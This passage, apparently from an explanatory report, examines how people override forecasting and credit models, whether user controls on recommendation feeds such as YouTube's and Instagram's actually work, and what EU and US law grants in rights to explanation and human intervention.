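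*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when it had little historical data or when conditions were very uncertain. In those situations, a person is most likely to know something the data don't contain. The research also found that overrides could do harm when managers were under pressure from other people or had incentives that conflicted with accuracy.

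*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved the result when the people were better than the AI, but made it worse when the AI was better. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

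This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can fail it and still do better than people working alone. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models. Better models don't necessarily make the problem smaller, because people have to override a more accurate model more selectively, as the loan officers' figures showed.

Newer studies show that people reject correct advice and are also influenced by wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people from the United States Military Academy had to identify aircraft with the help of advice. Both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate (45.1% and 44.4%), and did so more often than they accepted wrong advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed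 AI system, and found that incorrect support affected their judgements. Giving people more or less power would not fix either problem, because the difficulty is in telling good advice from bad.

### When does an override help?

For a yes-or-no decision, the earlier rule was that people must intervene much more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. A similar rule applies to forecasts. Let e be the model's error, meaning the true value minus its forecast, and let a be the user's adjustment. The remaining error is e − a, so the improvement in squared error is

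e² − (e − a)² = 2ae − a²

In a single case, this is positive if the adjustment goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error. Over many cases, adjustments help only if

average of (a × e) > half the average of a²

The left side is large when people make big adjustments where the model is badly wrong. People who know nothing about the model's errors are as likely to move a forecast the wrong way as the right way, so for them the left side averages about zero. The right side is positive whenever people adjust anything, so these uninformed adjustments do harm.

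An override is therefore useful only if the user has information the model lacks and uses it selectively. In an invented example, a merchant reviews sales forecasts for 100 products. The model has no data on a local festival, so its forecasts for ten products are 20 units too low. Its other 90 forecasts are exactly right. The merchant knows about the festival and would add 20 units to each of the ten, but she also has hunches about the other 90 and would move each of those forecasts up or down by 10 units.

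| What the merchant may do | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,000 |
| Make any changes she likes | 9,000 |
| Change each forecast by up to 5 units | 4,500 |
| Make ten changes of any size, and use them on the festival products | 0 |
| Make ten changes of any size, and use them on hunches | 5,000 |

The merchant has valuable knowledge, but without limits she makes the forecasts much worse, because her 90 hunches outweigh her ten good corrections. The cap on size limits the harm from her hunches, but it also blocks most of the festival correction. A limit on the number of changes gives the best result if she chooses her changes well and a poor one if she doesn't.

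This helps to explain why studies of different tasks seem to support different limits. People ranking states by airline passengers had little private information, so large changes mostly added errors and a cap on size worked better. Forecasters in supply-chain companies often have such information. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and others, which found that these experts' large adjustments improved the forecasts, while many of their small ones were unnecessary. A tight cap on size would have blocked the useful large adjustments while still allowing the unnecessary small ones. Asking for a written reason might work better there, since few people would bother to write one for a minor hunch.

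### Copying, gaming and harm to other people

Poor accuracy is not the only reason to limit what users can do. Sokol and Flach's warning that people can copy a model by questioning it is easy to illustrate with the loan formula. Suppose the bank's website shows the chance of approval-worthy repayment, rounded to two decimals, for any details a visitor enters. A competitor first sets income, missed payment and job tenure to 0, and gets 0.27. Setting each of them to 1 in turn gives 0.45, 0.10 and 0.38. The competitor converts each probability p into log-odds:

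z = ln(p / (1 − p))

The results are −0.99, −0.20, −2.20 and −0.49. Subtracting the first from each of the others gives weights of about 0.79, −1.20 and 0.51, almost the same as the bank's 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5.

The competitor needed only four questions to copy this model, and an honest applicant might ask as many, so limiting the number of questions would not protect it. A limit would better protect a large neural network, because copying one takes far more questions. The bank could also show only "approved" or "refused", which would slow the competitor down but would not tell applicants how close the decision was.

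Gaming means improving a score without improving what it is meant to measure. The refused applicant learned earlier that an income of 2.125 would bring approval. A better job would raise her income and make her more likely to repay. Having a relative pay money into her account for a month would raise her score just as much without making repayment more likely. The best defence is probably to check where the income comes from, since hiding the formula would also keep honest applicants from learning what to improve.

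Operators can game a model too. An officer who earns a commission on each loan could use her 0.10 allowance to push every borderline applicant over the threshold. Such discretion may harm other people. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that gave local managers power over prices, and the managers tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Such harm is harder to notice when an edit to the model affects cases the editor never sees.

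People can also use a control without understanding it, like the health worker who raised the diabetes model's accuracy but couldn't say why. This matters less when they can see all the consequences. A bank can reasonably give officers wide power over a single file, where they can see the evidence, and much less over a weight that affects every applicant.

### Responsible for a result one cannot change

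A serious weakness of these arguments for limits is that a tight limit can leave people answerable for mistakes they had no power to correct. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention an automatic pricing algorithm that listed a textbook for $23 million. An employee who could change prices by at most 10% could have brought it down to only $20.7 million. They also mention an algorithm that priced thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Caps on the size of a change work well when a model makes ordinary errors, but they fail when a person's help would be most valuable and most obviously right.

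The bank's officers have the same problem. Suppose the model gets 40 of 200 applications wrong, and 12 of those have scores between 0.40 and 0.60. An officer who recognises every error can still correct only 12 with her 0.10 allowance, so the final accuracy can't exceed 86%. If the bank puts her name on all 200 decisions, it makes her responsible for 28 errors that she could see but not change. Before blaming her for any of them, the bank should work out

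share of errors within reach = errors the operator has the power to correct / all the model's errors

The share here is 30%. If it were close to zero, a legal duty to have a human oversee decisions would do little for applicants.

Users who are allowed to intervene may still be unable to do so effectively. Tsamados and colleagues write that people who only supervise an automated system tend to lose track of what it is doing. Their skills decline, they become less alert to warning signs, and they are slow to act when something goes wrong. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of a flight from Rio to Paris, operators could neither work out why their systems had failed nor recover from the failure. Organisations sometimes respond to such weaknesses by automating more, which gives people even less practice.

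A bank could avoid much of this with two levels of power. Officers could make small changes on their own, and larger ones after writing down the evidence and getting a colleague's approval. They would also need a way to stop a decision immediately while somebody investigates. These rules would limit changes based on hunches while still letting officers correct the model when it is badly wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues tested each limit separately, so their experiments can't show how well the combination would work.

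The bank could find out by asking officers to record the changes they would make, without applying them at first, and comparing both versions with what later happens. It could then give more power to the officers whose changes would have helped. The trial would need to run for some time, because the pharmacy managers began to use their power over prices only after two months. The bank would also learn little about refused applicants unless it lent to a few of them to see whether they repaid.

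## Do the controls on recommendation feeds work?

It is unusually hard for users to tell whether a control on a social media feed does anything, because they never see the posts that a different setting would have shown them. A bank, by contrast, can compare its officers' changes with what later happens to the loans.

### From a profile to a ranking

A *recommender system* chooses and orders items such as posts, videos or articles for each user. It builds a profile of the user's interests from data about them, collects candidate items, scores each one for how well it fits the profile, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top.

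RIMA, a system that recommends scientific papers, follows these steps in a fairly simple form. Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details*, describe how it extracts key phrases from a researcher's own publications and links them to a knowledge base, so that two names for one subject count as a single interest. Each interest has a weight, and RIMA starts with the five heaviest. It fetches papers related to them, then converts the interests and each paper's key phrases into lists of numbers, a and b, and compares them:

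similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. RIMA recommends the ten most similar papers, initially leaving out any with a similarity of 40% or less.

A small example with invented numbers shows what happens when a user changes one weight, though a real social media feed draws on much more data. Suppose a feed scores each post by multiplying the user's weight for each topic by how much the post is about that topic, then adding up the results. The user's weights are 0.6 for cooking, 0.7 for running and 0.9 for celebrity news. She is tired of gossip, so she lowers the weight for celebrity news to 0.3.

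| Post | Cooking | Running | Celebrity news | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An actor's divorce | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| A singer's favourite recipe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| A marathon training plan | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The order reverses. The training plan moves from last to first although its score stays the same, because its rank also depends on the other items' scores. The recipe loses more than 40% of its score. With thousands of candidates, this drop could put it too far down the feed to be seen, even though the user never asked to see less cooking.

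### Where the user can step in

The topic weight is only one of the things a platform can let people change.

| Where the user acts | Example | Effect on the three posts |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | She deletes "celebrity news" from her profile | The divorce story scores 0 and the recipe 0.30 |
| Topic weight | She lowers celebrity news from 0.9 to 0.3 | The order reverses |
| Single item | She marks the divorce story "not interested" | That post goes, but similar ones may still appear |
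| Data collection | She stops the platform from using what she watches | The weights may change, depending on what other data it has |
| Personalisation | She switches it off and sees the newest posts first | Her weights no longer matter |

Researchers have built several of these controls into news recommenders. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), some participants had an "Interest" slider to adjust the number of articles on a topic. POPROX, a research platform that sends people personalised news, asks subscribers to rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale. European law requires the largest platforms to offer the option in the last row of the table.

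The effect of changing data collection is the hardest to predict. If the user also often searches for celebrities, excluding her viewing history may leave the celebrity weight almost unchanged. Her feed would then stay much the same, though she would have gained some privacy, which may be what she wanted.

### Feeling in control of a feed

Some designers want to give people finer control over such data. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for five types of data: demographics, searches, interactions such as clicks and viewing time, declared interests, and the activity of friends and similar users. A coloured icon on each item shows which type contributed most to the recommendation and roughly how much. Someone who turned up "interaction patterns" should then see more of the green icons that represent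 it, so she could check whether the slider works.

The 19 people interviewed said these features helped them interpret the recommendations and trust the system. But they were responding to a simulation made in a design program, so the interviews can't show whether a real feed would follow the slider settings.

Members of the same team had earlier run an experiment with 161 people that introduced two kinds of control, one over the data the system collects and the other over how closely it tailors content to the user. Each participant saw one version, and the versions differed in how much they revealed and what people could adjust. Transparency alone did not give people a sense of agency, and it could leave them feeling more powerless than seeing only the results. Combining transparency with controls significantly increased their sense of agency, especially when the controls acted directly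 on the results.

This fits Renner's finding with the email classifier that people who saw explanations but could not respond to them had the worst experience. Learning that a feed uses your age and your friends' activity is not very welcome if you can't do anything about it. Controls over the results may have had an advantage partly because people could see an effect quickly.

*Out of control?* similarly reports that, among 248 people who used a news recommender, those who could adjust its settings felt a greater sense of agency. Designers who want people to feel in control of a feed therefore have good reason to add settings, but these results would look much the same if the settings worked badly.

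### A slider that shuffled the posts

*The Illusion of Control* (2018) describes two linked studies, one with interviews and one online, in which people used an experimental feed of Twitter posts whose controls did not always work. For example, a "popularity" slider in some cases put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked.

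A slider that reorders posts at random could seem to work. Suppose someone asks for less popular posts and the system shuffles them. If the old order was also random, the new top post will be less popular than the old one about half the time, so a user who is looking for a change will often find one.

When the feed did not do what people expected, they often blamed themselves, whether the controls were real or random. This is worrying for a company that relies on complaints to find broken settings, because someone who thinks she chose the wrong setting will probably try another one instead of reporting a fault.

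Satisfaction can't show that a control works, because working and dummy controls can both raise it. Even a working control may please people without improving their recommendations. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) summarises earlier research in which control made people more satisfied even when the recommendations became less accurate. Dissatisfaction is equally hard to interpret, since a slider may do exactly what someone asked and still make her feed duller.

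Dummy controls may not always be so persuasive. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, who chose between options such as lottery tickets with identical odds. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred, unless it improved their chances. Both findings can be true because people can enjoy having a setting without expecting a better result from it. A feed is also much harder to check than a lottery ticket. Still, the larger set of experiments is a reason to test each interface for a placebo effect rather than assume there is one.

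### What YouTube's buttons did in 2022

A proper test compares the recommendations that follow a click with those that would have appeared without it. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, did this for YouTube with data from 22,722 volunteers who used RegretsReporter, a research tool made by the Mozilla Foundation. As Digital Trends described, the tool placed a "Stop Recommending" button on recommended videos. A randomised controlled test then compared the kinds of feedback that people can send to YouTube. The results took the form

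share prevented = 1 − (rate of unwanted recommendations with the feedback / rate without it)

If 100 of every 1,000 later recommendations were unwanted without any feedback and 89 were unwanted with it, the feedback would have prevented 11%.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
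| "Not interested" | 11% |

Every button had some effect, but the two that most directly express an opinion about a video did very little. Even the most effective button prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations. One user quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* complained that blocked sources "eventually return".

YouTube objected that the researchers had misunderstood the tools. According to Fudzilla (2022), a spokesperson said the tools block a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. This is a fair point about how to read the figures. If a user rejects one video about a diet and YouTube then recommends a similar one from another channel, the button may have worked as YouTube intended, even though the user still sees what she wanted to avoid. The distinction would also help explain why blocking a channel,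 which removes many videos at once, worked better than rejecting a single video.

Even if this objection is right, the label is still a problem, because most people would probably take "Not interested" to refer to a subject. If the button covers only one video, the interface should make that clear, and people who want to avoid the subject need another control.

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* also included a survey of 2,757 participants. Press reports of the answers differ, perhaps because they refer to different questions. In one, 39% felt that the controls made no difference, while Digital Trends wrote that 68% felt the algorithm completely ignored their interests. The volunteers had chosen to use a tool for reporting videos they regretted seeing, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most YouTube users, which makes the survey a poor guide to general opinion. This selection bias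 matters less for the experiment, which compared volunteers with one another.

### What later work has added

The 2022 figures may no longer describe YouTube, but people still report similar problems with feedback buttons. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), marking a post "Not interested" was the most common form of deliberate feedback, mentioned by 21 participants. Some said platforms responded slowly or hardly at all, and that they had to repeat the feedback before anything changed. Interviews can't show how much the feed changed, but a delay makes it much harder for users to connect a change with something they did.

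Developers have trouble making controls work even when they want to. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes the design of POPROX. Commercial news services often let readers declare their interests, but the POPROX team could not find any research that used such declarations to recommend news. The team built its own method, which seemed to work acceptably well, but still had difficulty ensuring that readers' topic ratings had the intended effect.

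The controls are hard to evaluate partly because it is hard to know what people saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an internal audit of a news recommender, combines 1,583 user profiles, the lists of articles the system generated, and readers' clicks. This makes it possible to compare what people said they wanted, what the system offered and what they opened. But the logs show only that an article was on a user's list, not whether it appeared on her screen, and they don't cover every day. Outside researchers usually have less data than this, and an internal audit requires a platform that is willing to investigate its own system.

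### Instagram's list of inferred interests

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature now shows people some of what the app's system has inferred about them. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the feature launched in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos. The company extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. By then it was available worldwide in English.

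Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can ask for more or less of a topic, or add a new one, and the change applies to all three parts of the app. Posts recommended because of one of these topics have a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to see related posts or update their preferences.

Instagram's topic list improves on a "Not interested" button. A user who finds "pregnancy" on her list knows what the system has inferred and can correct it directly, instead of rejecting posts about prams one at a time. But Instagram doesn't say that it shows users how much each topic counts, or how topics compare with other signals such as viewing time. The list may also be incomplete, and users can't check it against the model.

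The feature also limits what people can ask for. Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that a request for "posts from people I follow" failed because the controls deal only with topics. Later that month, Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that further experiments with the feature still did not address some of users' biggest requests. Many people may care more about who posts something than what it is about, and they can't express that preference through a list of topics, however accurately the feed follows it.

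Instagram promises that recommendations will adapt, but its announcement contains no measurements. Bell's attempt is independent evidence of what the control accepts, but it doesn't show how closely the feed follows a valid request. The labels let users confirm that a new interest is producing posts, but users can judge a request for less of something only by the absence of posts.

An independent tester could use pairs of accounts with the same history, ask for fewer celebrity posts on one of each pair, and count such posts for two weeks before and after:

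effect of the setting = fall in the adjusted accounts − fall in the unadjusted accounts

If celebrity posts fall from 20% to 12% of the feed on adjusted accounts and from 20% to 18% on unadjusted ones, the setting accounts for 6 points of the 8-point drop. The unadjusted accounts are necessary because the supply of celebrity posts changes from week to week. An ordinary user can't use Explore as a comparison for Reels, since her request changes both. The tester should also count posts on other topics, such as recipes, in case the setting reduces those too.

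### When clicks contradict the request

A control that works at first may lose its effect if the system keeps learning from clicks. Suppose the user in the earlier example has lowered celebrity news to 0.3, and the feed adds 0.1 to a topic's weight each time she opens a post about it. After four careless clicks, the weight is 0.7, and the divorce story scores 0.70 and ranks above the training plan again. Two more clicks restore the original 0.9, even though she still wants less celebrity news.

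Clicks are a poor measure of what people want to keep seeing. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that lets people read and correct their interests in plain language. For 41% of the displayed interests they rejected, users said they had viewed the content without being personally interested. Another 29% had been temporary interests, and only 21% were of no personal interest at all. These figures don't show how often the system was wrong overall, but most of its mistakes seem to have come from giving too much weight to real behaviour.

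Watch time can be just as misleading. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that users of a video platform sometimes flagged videos with high watch times as unwanted. A person may watch an upsetting video to the end and not want another, but a system that learned only from watch time would treat the viewing as a sign of strong interest.

Platforms needn't always believe what people say they want. Someone may ask for more foreign news because she thinks she ought to read it, then ignore every article. It seems sensible to treat requests for more of something differently from requests for less. A request for less should set a limit that clicks can't raise, because a mistake does the user little harm and she can remove the limit. A request for more can add many posts at first, then fewer if she never opens them, as long as the interface shows her that this has happened.

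Platforms have a commercial reason not to let users control their recommendations. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* points out that Instagram's owner, Meta, relies on recommendations to keep people using its apps, so letting users change them is a risk. The article predicts that few people will bother to make changes and suggests that Meta is counting on this, but it gives no figures for either claim. It also quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who acknowledges users' lack of control, writing that "you don't really get to tell it what you want".

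The prediction of low use is still plausible. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, only three participants mentioned choosing topics of interest, while 21 had used "Not interested". About a third of participants in the concept experiments never changed a concept, even though researchers had invited them to explore. Editing a feed also takes people away from what they opened the app to do.

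Some people don't use controls because they can't say what is wrong with their feed. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* argues that topic settings require users to know which adjustment to make, when they may only have a sense that something is off. Showing them the interests the model has inferred should help, since it is easier to spot a wrong entry on a list than to think of it unprompted. It won't help someone who is bored with a feed that matches her interests perfectly.

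Low use also affects how researchers should judge a control. If 5% of users adjust a setting and it removes 40% of the unwanted posts they would otherwise see, unwanted posts across the platform fall by only about 2%, assuming everyone starts with the same number. The platform average would make a good control look almost useless, while a survey of the people who use it would miss the other 95%. Platforms could publish the share of people who use each control and its measured effect on those people's feeds, and let outside researchers check that effect with their own accounts.

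## What rights to an explanation and to intervention does the law give?

A platform usually decides whether to offer a topic slider, and a bank decides whether its officers may change a score, but European Union law limits this discretion. It provides for three kinds of power over an automated result, each held by a different person.

| Power | Who uses it | Main source | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
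| Override | The operator, such as a loan officer | AI Act, Article 14 | The outcome of one case |
| Human intervention | The affected person, such as a loan applicant | GDPR, Article 22(3) | The outcome of her own case, if the reviewer agrees |
| Choice of settings | The user of an online platform | Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | How the platform orders her own feed |

None of these is a right to edit a model. An officer can halve a weight only if the bank lets her, and an applicant who thinks the weight is unfair can only argue for a different decision. A data protection authority can go further and order a company to bring its use of personal data into line with the law, which might require changing its model.

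### Decisions made without a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

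A company that relies on a contract or on consent must provide safeguards. Under Article 22(3), these must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. These rights make a decision *contestable*, meaning that the affected person can challenge it and have someone reconsider it, though the challenge may not succeed.

Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right to ask a company whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, the company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the processing means for them.

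Human intervention is useful only if the reviewer has real power. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines human intervention as mediation by someone with the competence and authority to change the algorithm's output. An officer who has only the capped override doesn't meet this definition for the applicant who scored 0.29.

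These rights apply to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so they don't apply when a bank's officers really do decide each application. A bank might therefore be tempted to add a final step in which a person approves whatever the model recommends.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

A related problem arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to erase some that she believed was wrong.

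SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to say which facts it had used or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to lenders.

If the Court had accepted that argument, she could have received no explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the lender's decision, and the lender generally couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court held instead that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company breaks it by making such a decision without a valid exception, even if nobody complains.

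The Court did not define how strong the reliance has to be. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court accepted the German court's account that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that could show it often approved people with poor scores might get a different result.

The same reasoning could matter for a bank that runs its own model. If officers can reverse only borderline decisions, the model determines the outcome of every other case, even if an officer disagrees with it or signs the letter. A court could well conclude that those decisions are based solely on automated processing. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle this, because it concerned a score passed from one company to another.

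### Does handing over the formula count as an explanation?

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the authority responsible for enforcing the court's decision thought the company had done enough.

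When the customer challenged that, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. His list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate. What the company had told her suggested that her credit was good, which gave some reason for suspicion.

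The CJEU ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and why it produced their result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. According to the Court, neither a complex mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. But the complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

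The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Several of the interfaces described earlier provide this kind of what-if explanation. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the ruling, adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

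The right to an explanation exists because people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. An explanation that doesn't help them contest it has failed, however much it discloses. The expert's list would have given the customer plenty to check, but perhaps very little she could use to contest the decision.

The words "actually applied" should also worry companies that explain a large model with a surrogate model, which may be wrong about the case in question. A what-if answer avoids this problem if the company gets it by rerunning the real model with one fact changed, which it can do even when nobody understands how the model works internally.

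Trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the competing interests in each case.

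### What the bank must tell a refused applicant

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples refuses the loan automatically, with no officer involved, and the applicant asks for an explanation. The ruling suggests how a court might treat different replies from the bank.

| The bank's reply | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The loan formula with its four numbers | Probably not enough by itself |
| "We gave several factors equal weight" | Not enough, and also untrue of this model |
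| "We used your income, your job tenure and a missed payment. Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan" | Probably enough |
| "Our method is a trade secret" | The bank must show the method to the authority or court |

The formula is a borderline case. The Court objected to complex formulas, but this one is short enough to work out by hand. A table showing the applicant's values multiplied by the weights, with a sentence explaining the result, might well satisfy a judge. But many applicants would find the third reply easier to use.

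That reply also protects most of what the bank wants to keep secret. A competitor could copy the whole model from four exact probabilities, but would learn very little from knowing that one applicant would have been approved if they had not missed a payment.

The applicant now knows which fact to check. She can ask for a copy of her data under another part of Article 15, find the clerical error, and have it corrected under a separate GDPR right. With the corrected record, she would qualify for the loan. She can also contest the refusal under Article 22(3), and the bank must provide a reviewer who can approve the loan.

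An applicant who did miss the payment but thinks the bank treats it too severely has a harder case. Her data are correct, so she has nothing to rectify. She can explain that she was in hospital at the time and ask the reviewer to make an exception. If the reviewer agrees, she gets the loan, but the weight on a missed payment stays at −1.2 for later applicants in the same situation.

### What the AI Act adds

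The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on those who build and use AI systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

The article sets out what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before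 anyone acts on it.

This gives the operator a power but not a personal right against her employer. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that caps every officer's changes at 0.10 would struggle to reconcile that cap with a power to reverse the output in any situation. It could keep the cap for most officers if it gave a senior colleague full power and made it easy to refer cases to her.

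Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can ask for a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They can do this if an organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it helps people whom the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions leave out. It exists only where no other EU law already provides it, and it doesn't include a right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

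Much of this does not apply yet. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) confirmed the new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* had reported in April that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both wanted these fixed dates. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026.

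Article 14 will therefore apply to the bank's loan model from December 2027. It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which was also due to apply from August 2026, but the right depends on a system counting as high-risk. Until the high-risk rules apply, a bank could dispute whether the right has any effect, so an applicant refused a loan before then has a stronger case under the GDPR.

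### A choice of feed

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, including social media, requires all but the smallest platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the "main parameters" of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Platforms must explain which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the content appears.

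"Parameters" here means criteria such as viewing time or the accounts someone follows, not the numbers a model has learned. A platform could comply by stating that viewing time matters most, without revealing how much weight it gets or what the system has inferred about the user. Article 27 also does not require a platform to offer any options, so a user who wants less celebrity news has no legal right to a topic slider.

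Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each of their recommender systems that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as her interests. This option lets people turn personalisation off, but it doesn't help those who want a personalised feed that works better.

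Neither article sets how well a control must work, so a "Not interested" button that prevents 11% of unwanted recommendations doesn't obviously violate either one. A slider that secretly shuffled posts might still be unlawful, because the Act also forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive users.

### Has Article 22 changed?

Another part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but by November 2026 it had not become law. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), published on 10 November, still describes the changes as proposals. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

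The European Commission's proposal would change when a company can claim that automation is necessary for a contract. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights, that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, the company could justify automation by building its business model on it. For example, a lender that had dismissed all its loan officers could argue that it had to automate its decisions because it had no staff to make them.

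Her objection concerns when companies may automate, not what they must explain afterwards. The Council's position could also affect explanations. According to Lewis Silkin, a company could treat a request for data as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. This is unlikely to affect an applicant who asks once why she didn't get a loan, but a company might try to use the rule against organised campaigns.

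### Reasons without a reviewer

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation normally give a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

These rules apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, so nobody has to argue about how strongly the lender relied on a score. The notice also reaches people who would not have thought to ask for an explanation. For the applicant with the clerical error, the obvious reason for the notice to give would be "missed payment", and she would then know which record to check. If the error is in her credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute it, and the credit agency must normally investigate within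 30 days.

But neither law gives her a general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. A list of reasons can also be less useful than a what-if answer, because she can't tell from "insufficient income" whether she needs another £500 a year or another £20,000.

### Can people do what oversight rules expect?

Rules that put a person in charge of an algorithm assume that the person can recognise its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for such oversight and argued that, on the available evidence, people can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting its makers and the agencies using it avoid responsibility.

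The experiments described earlier give him considerable support, since people often reject good advice, accept bad advice, and can miss a large error even when they can see the model's weights. Calero Valdez and colleagues, writing before the AI Act was final, also warned that people can process only so much of what a system shows them. Given a lot of information, they may believe a result is right without checking it, and people who feel in control may perceive risks differently from those who don't. An interface could therefore meet the legal requirements and still make its users less careful.

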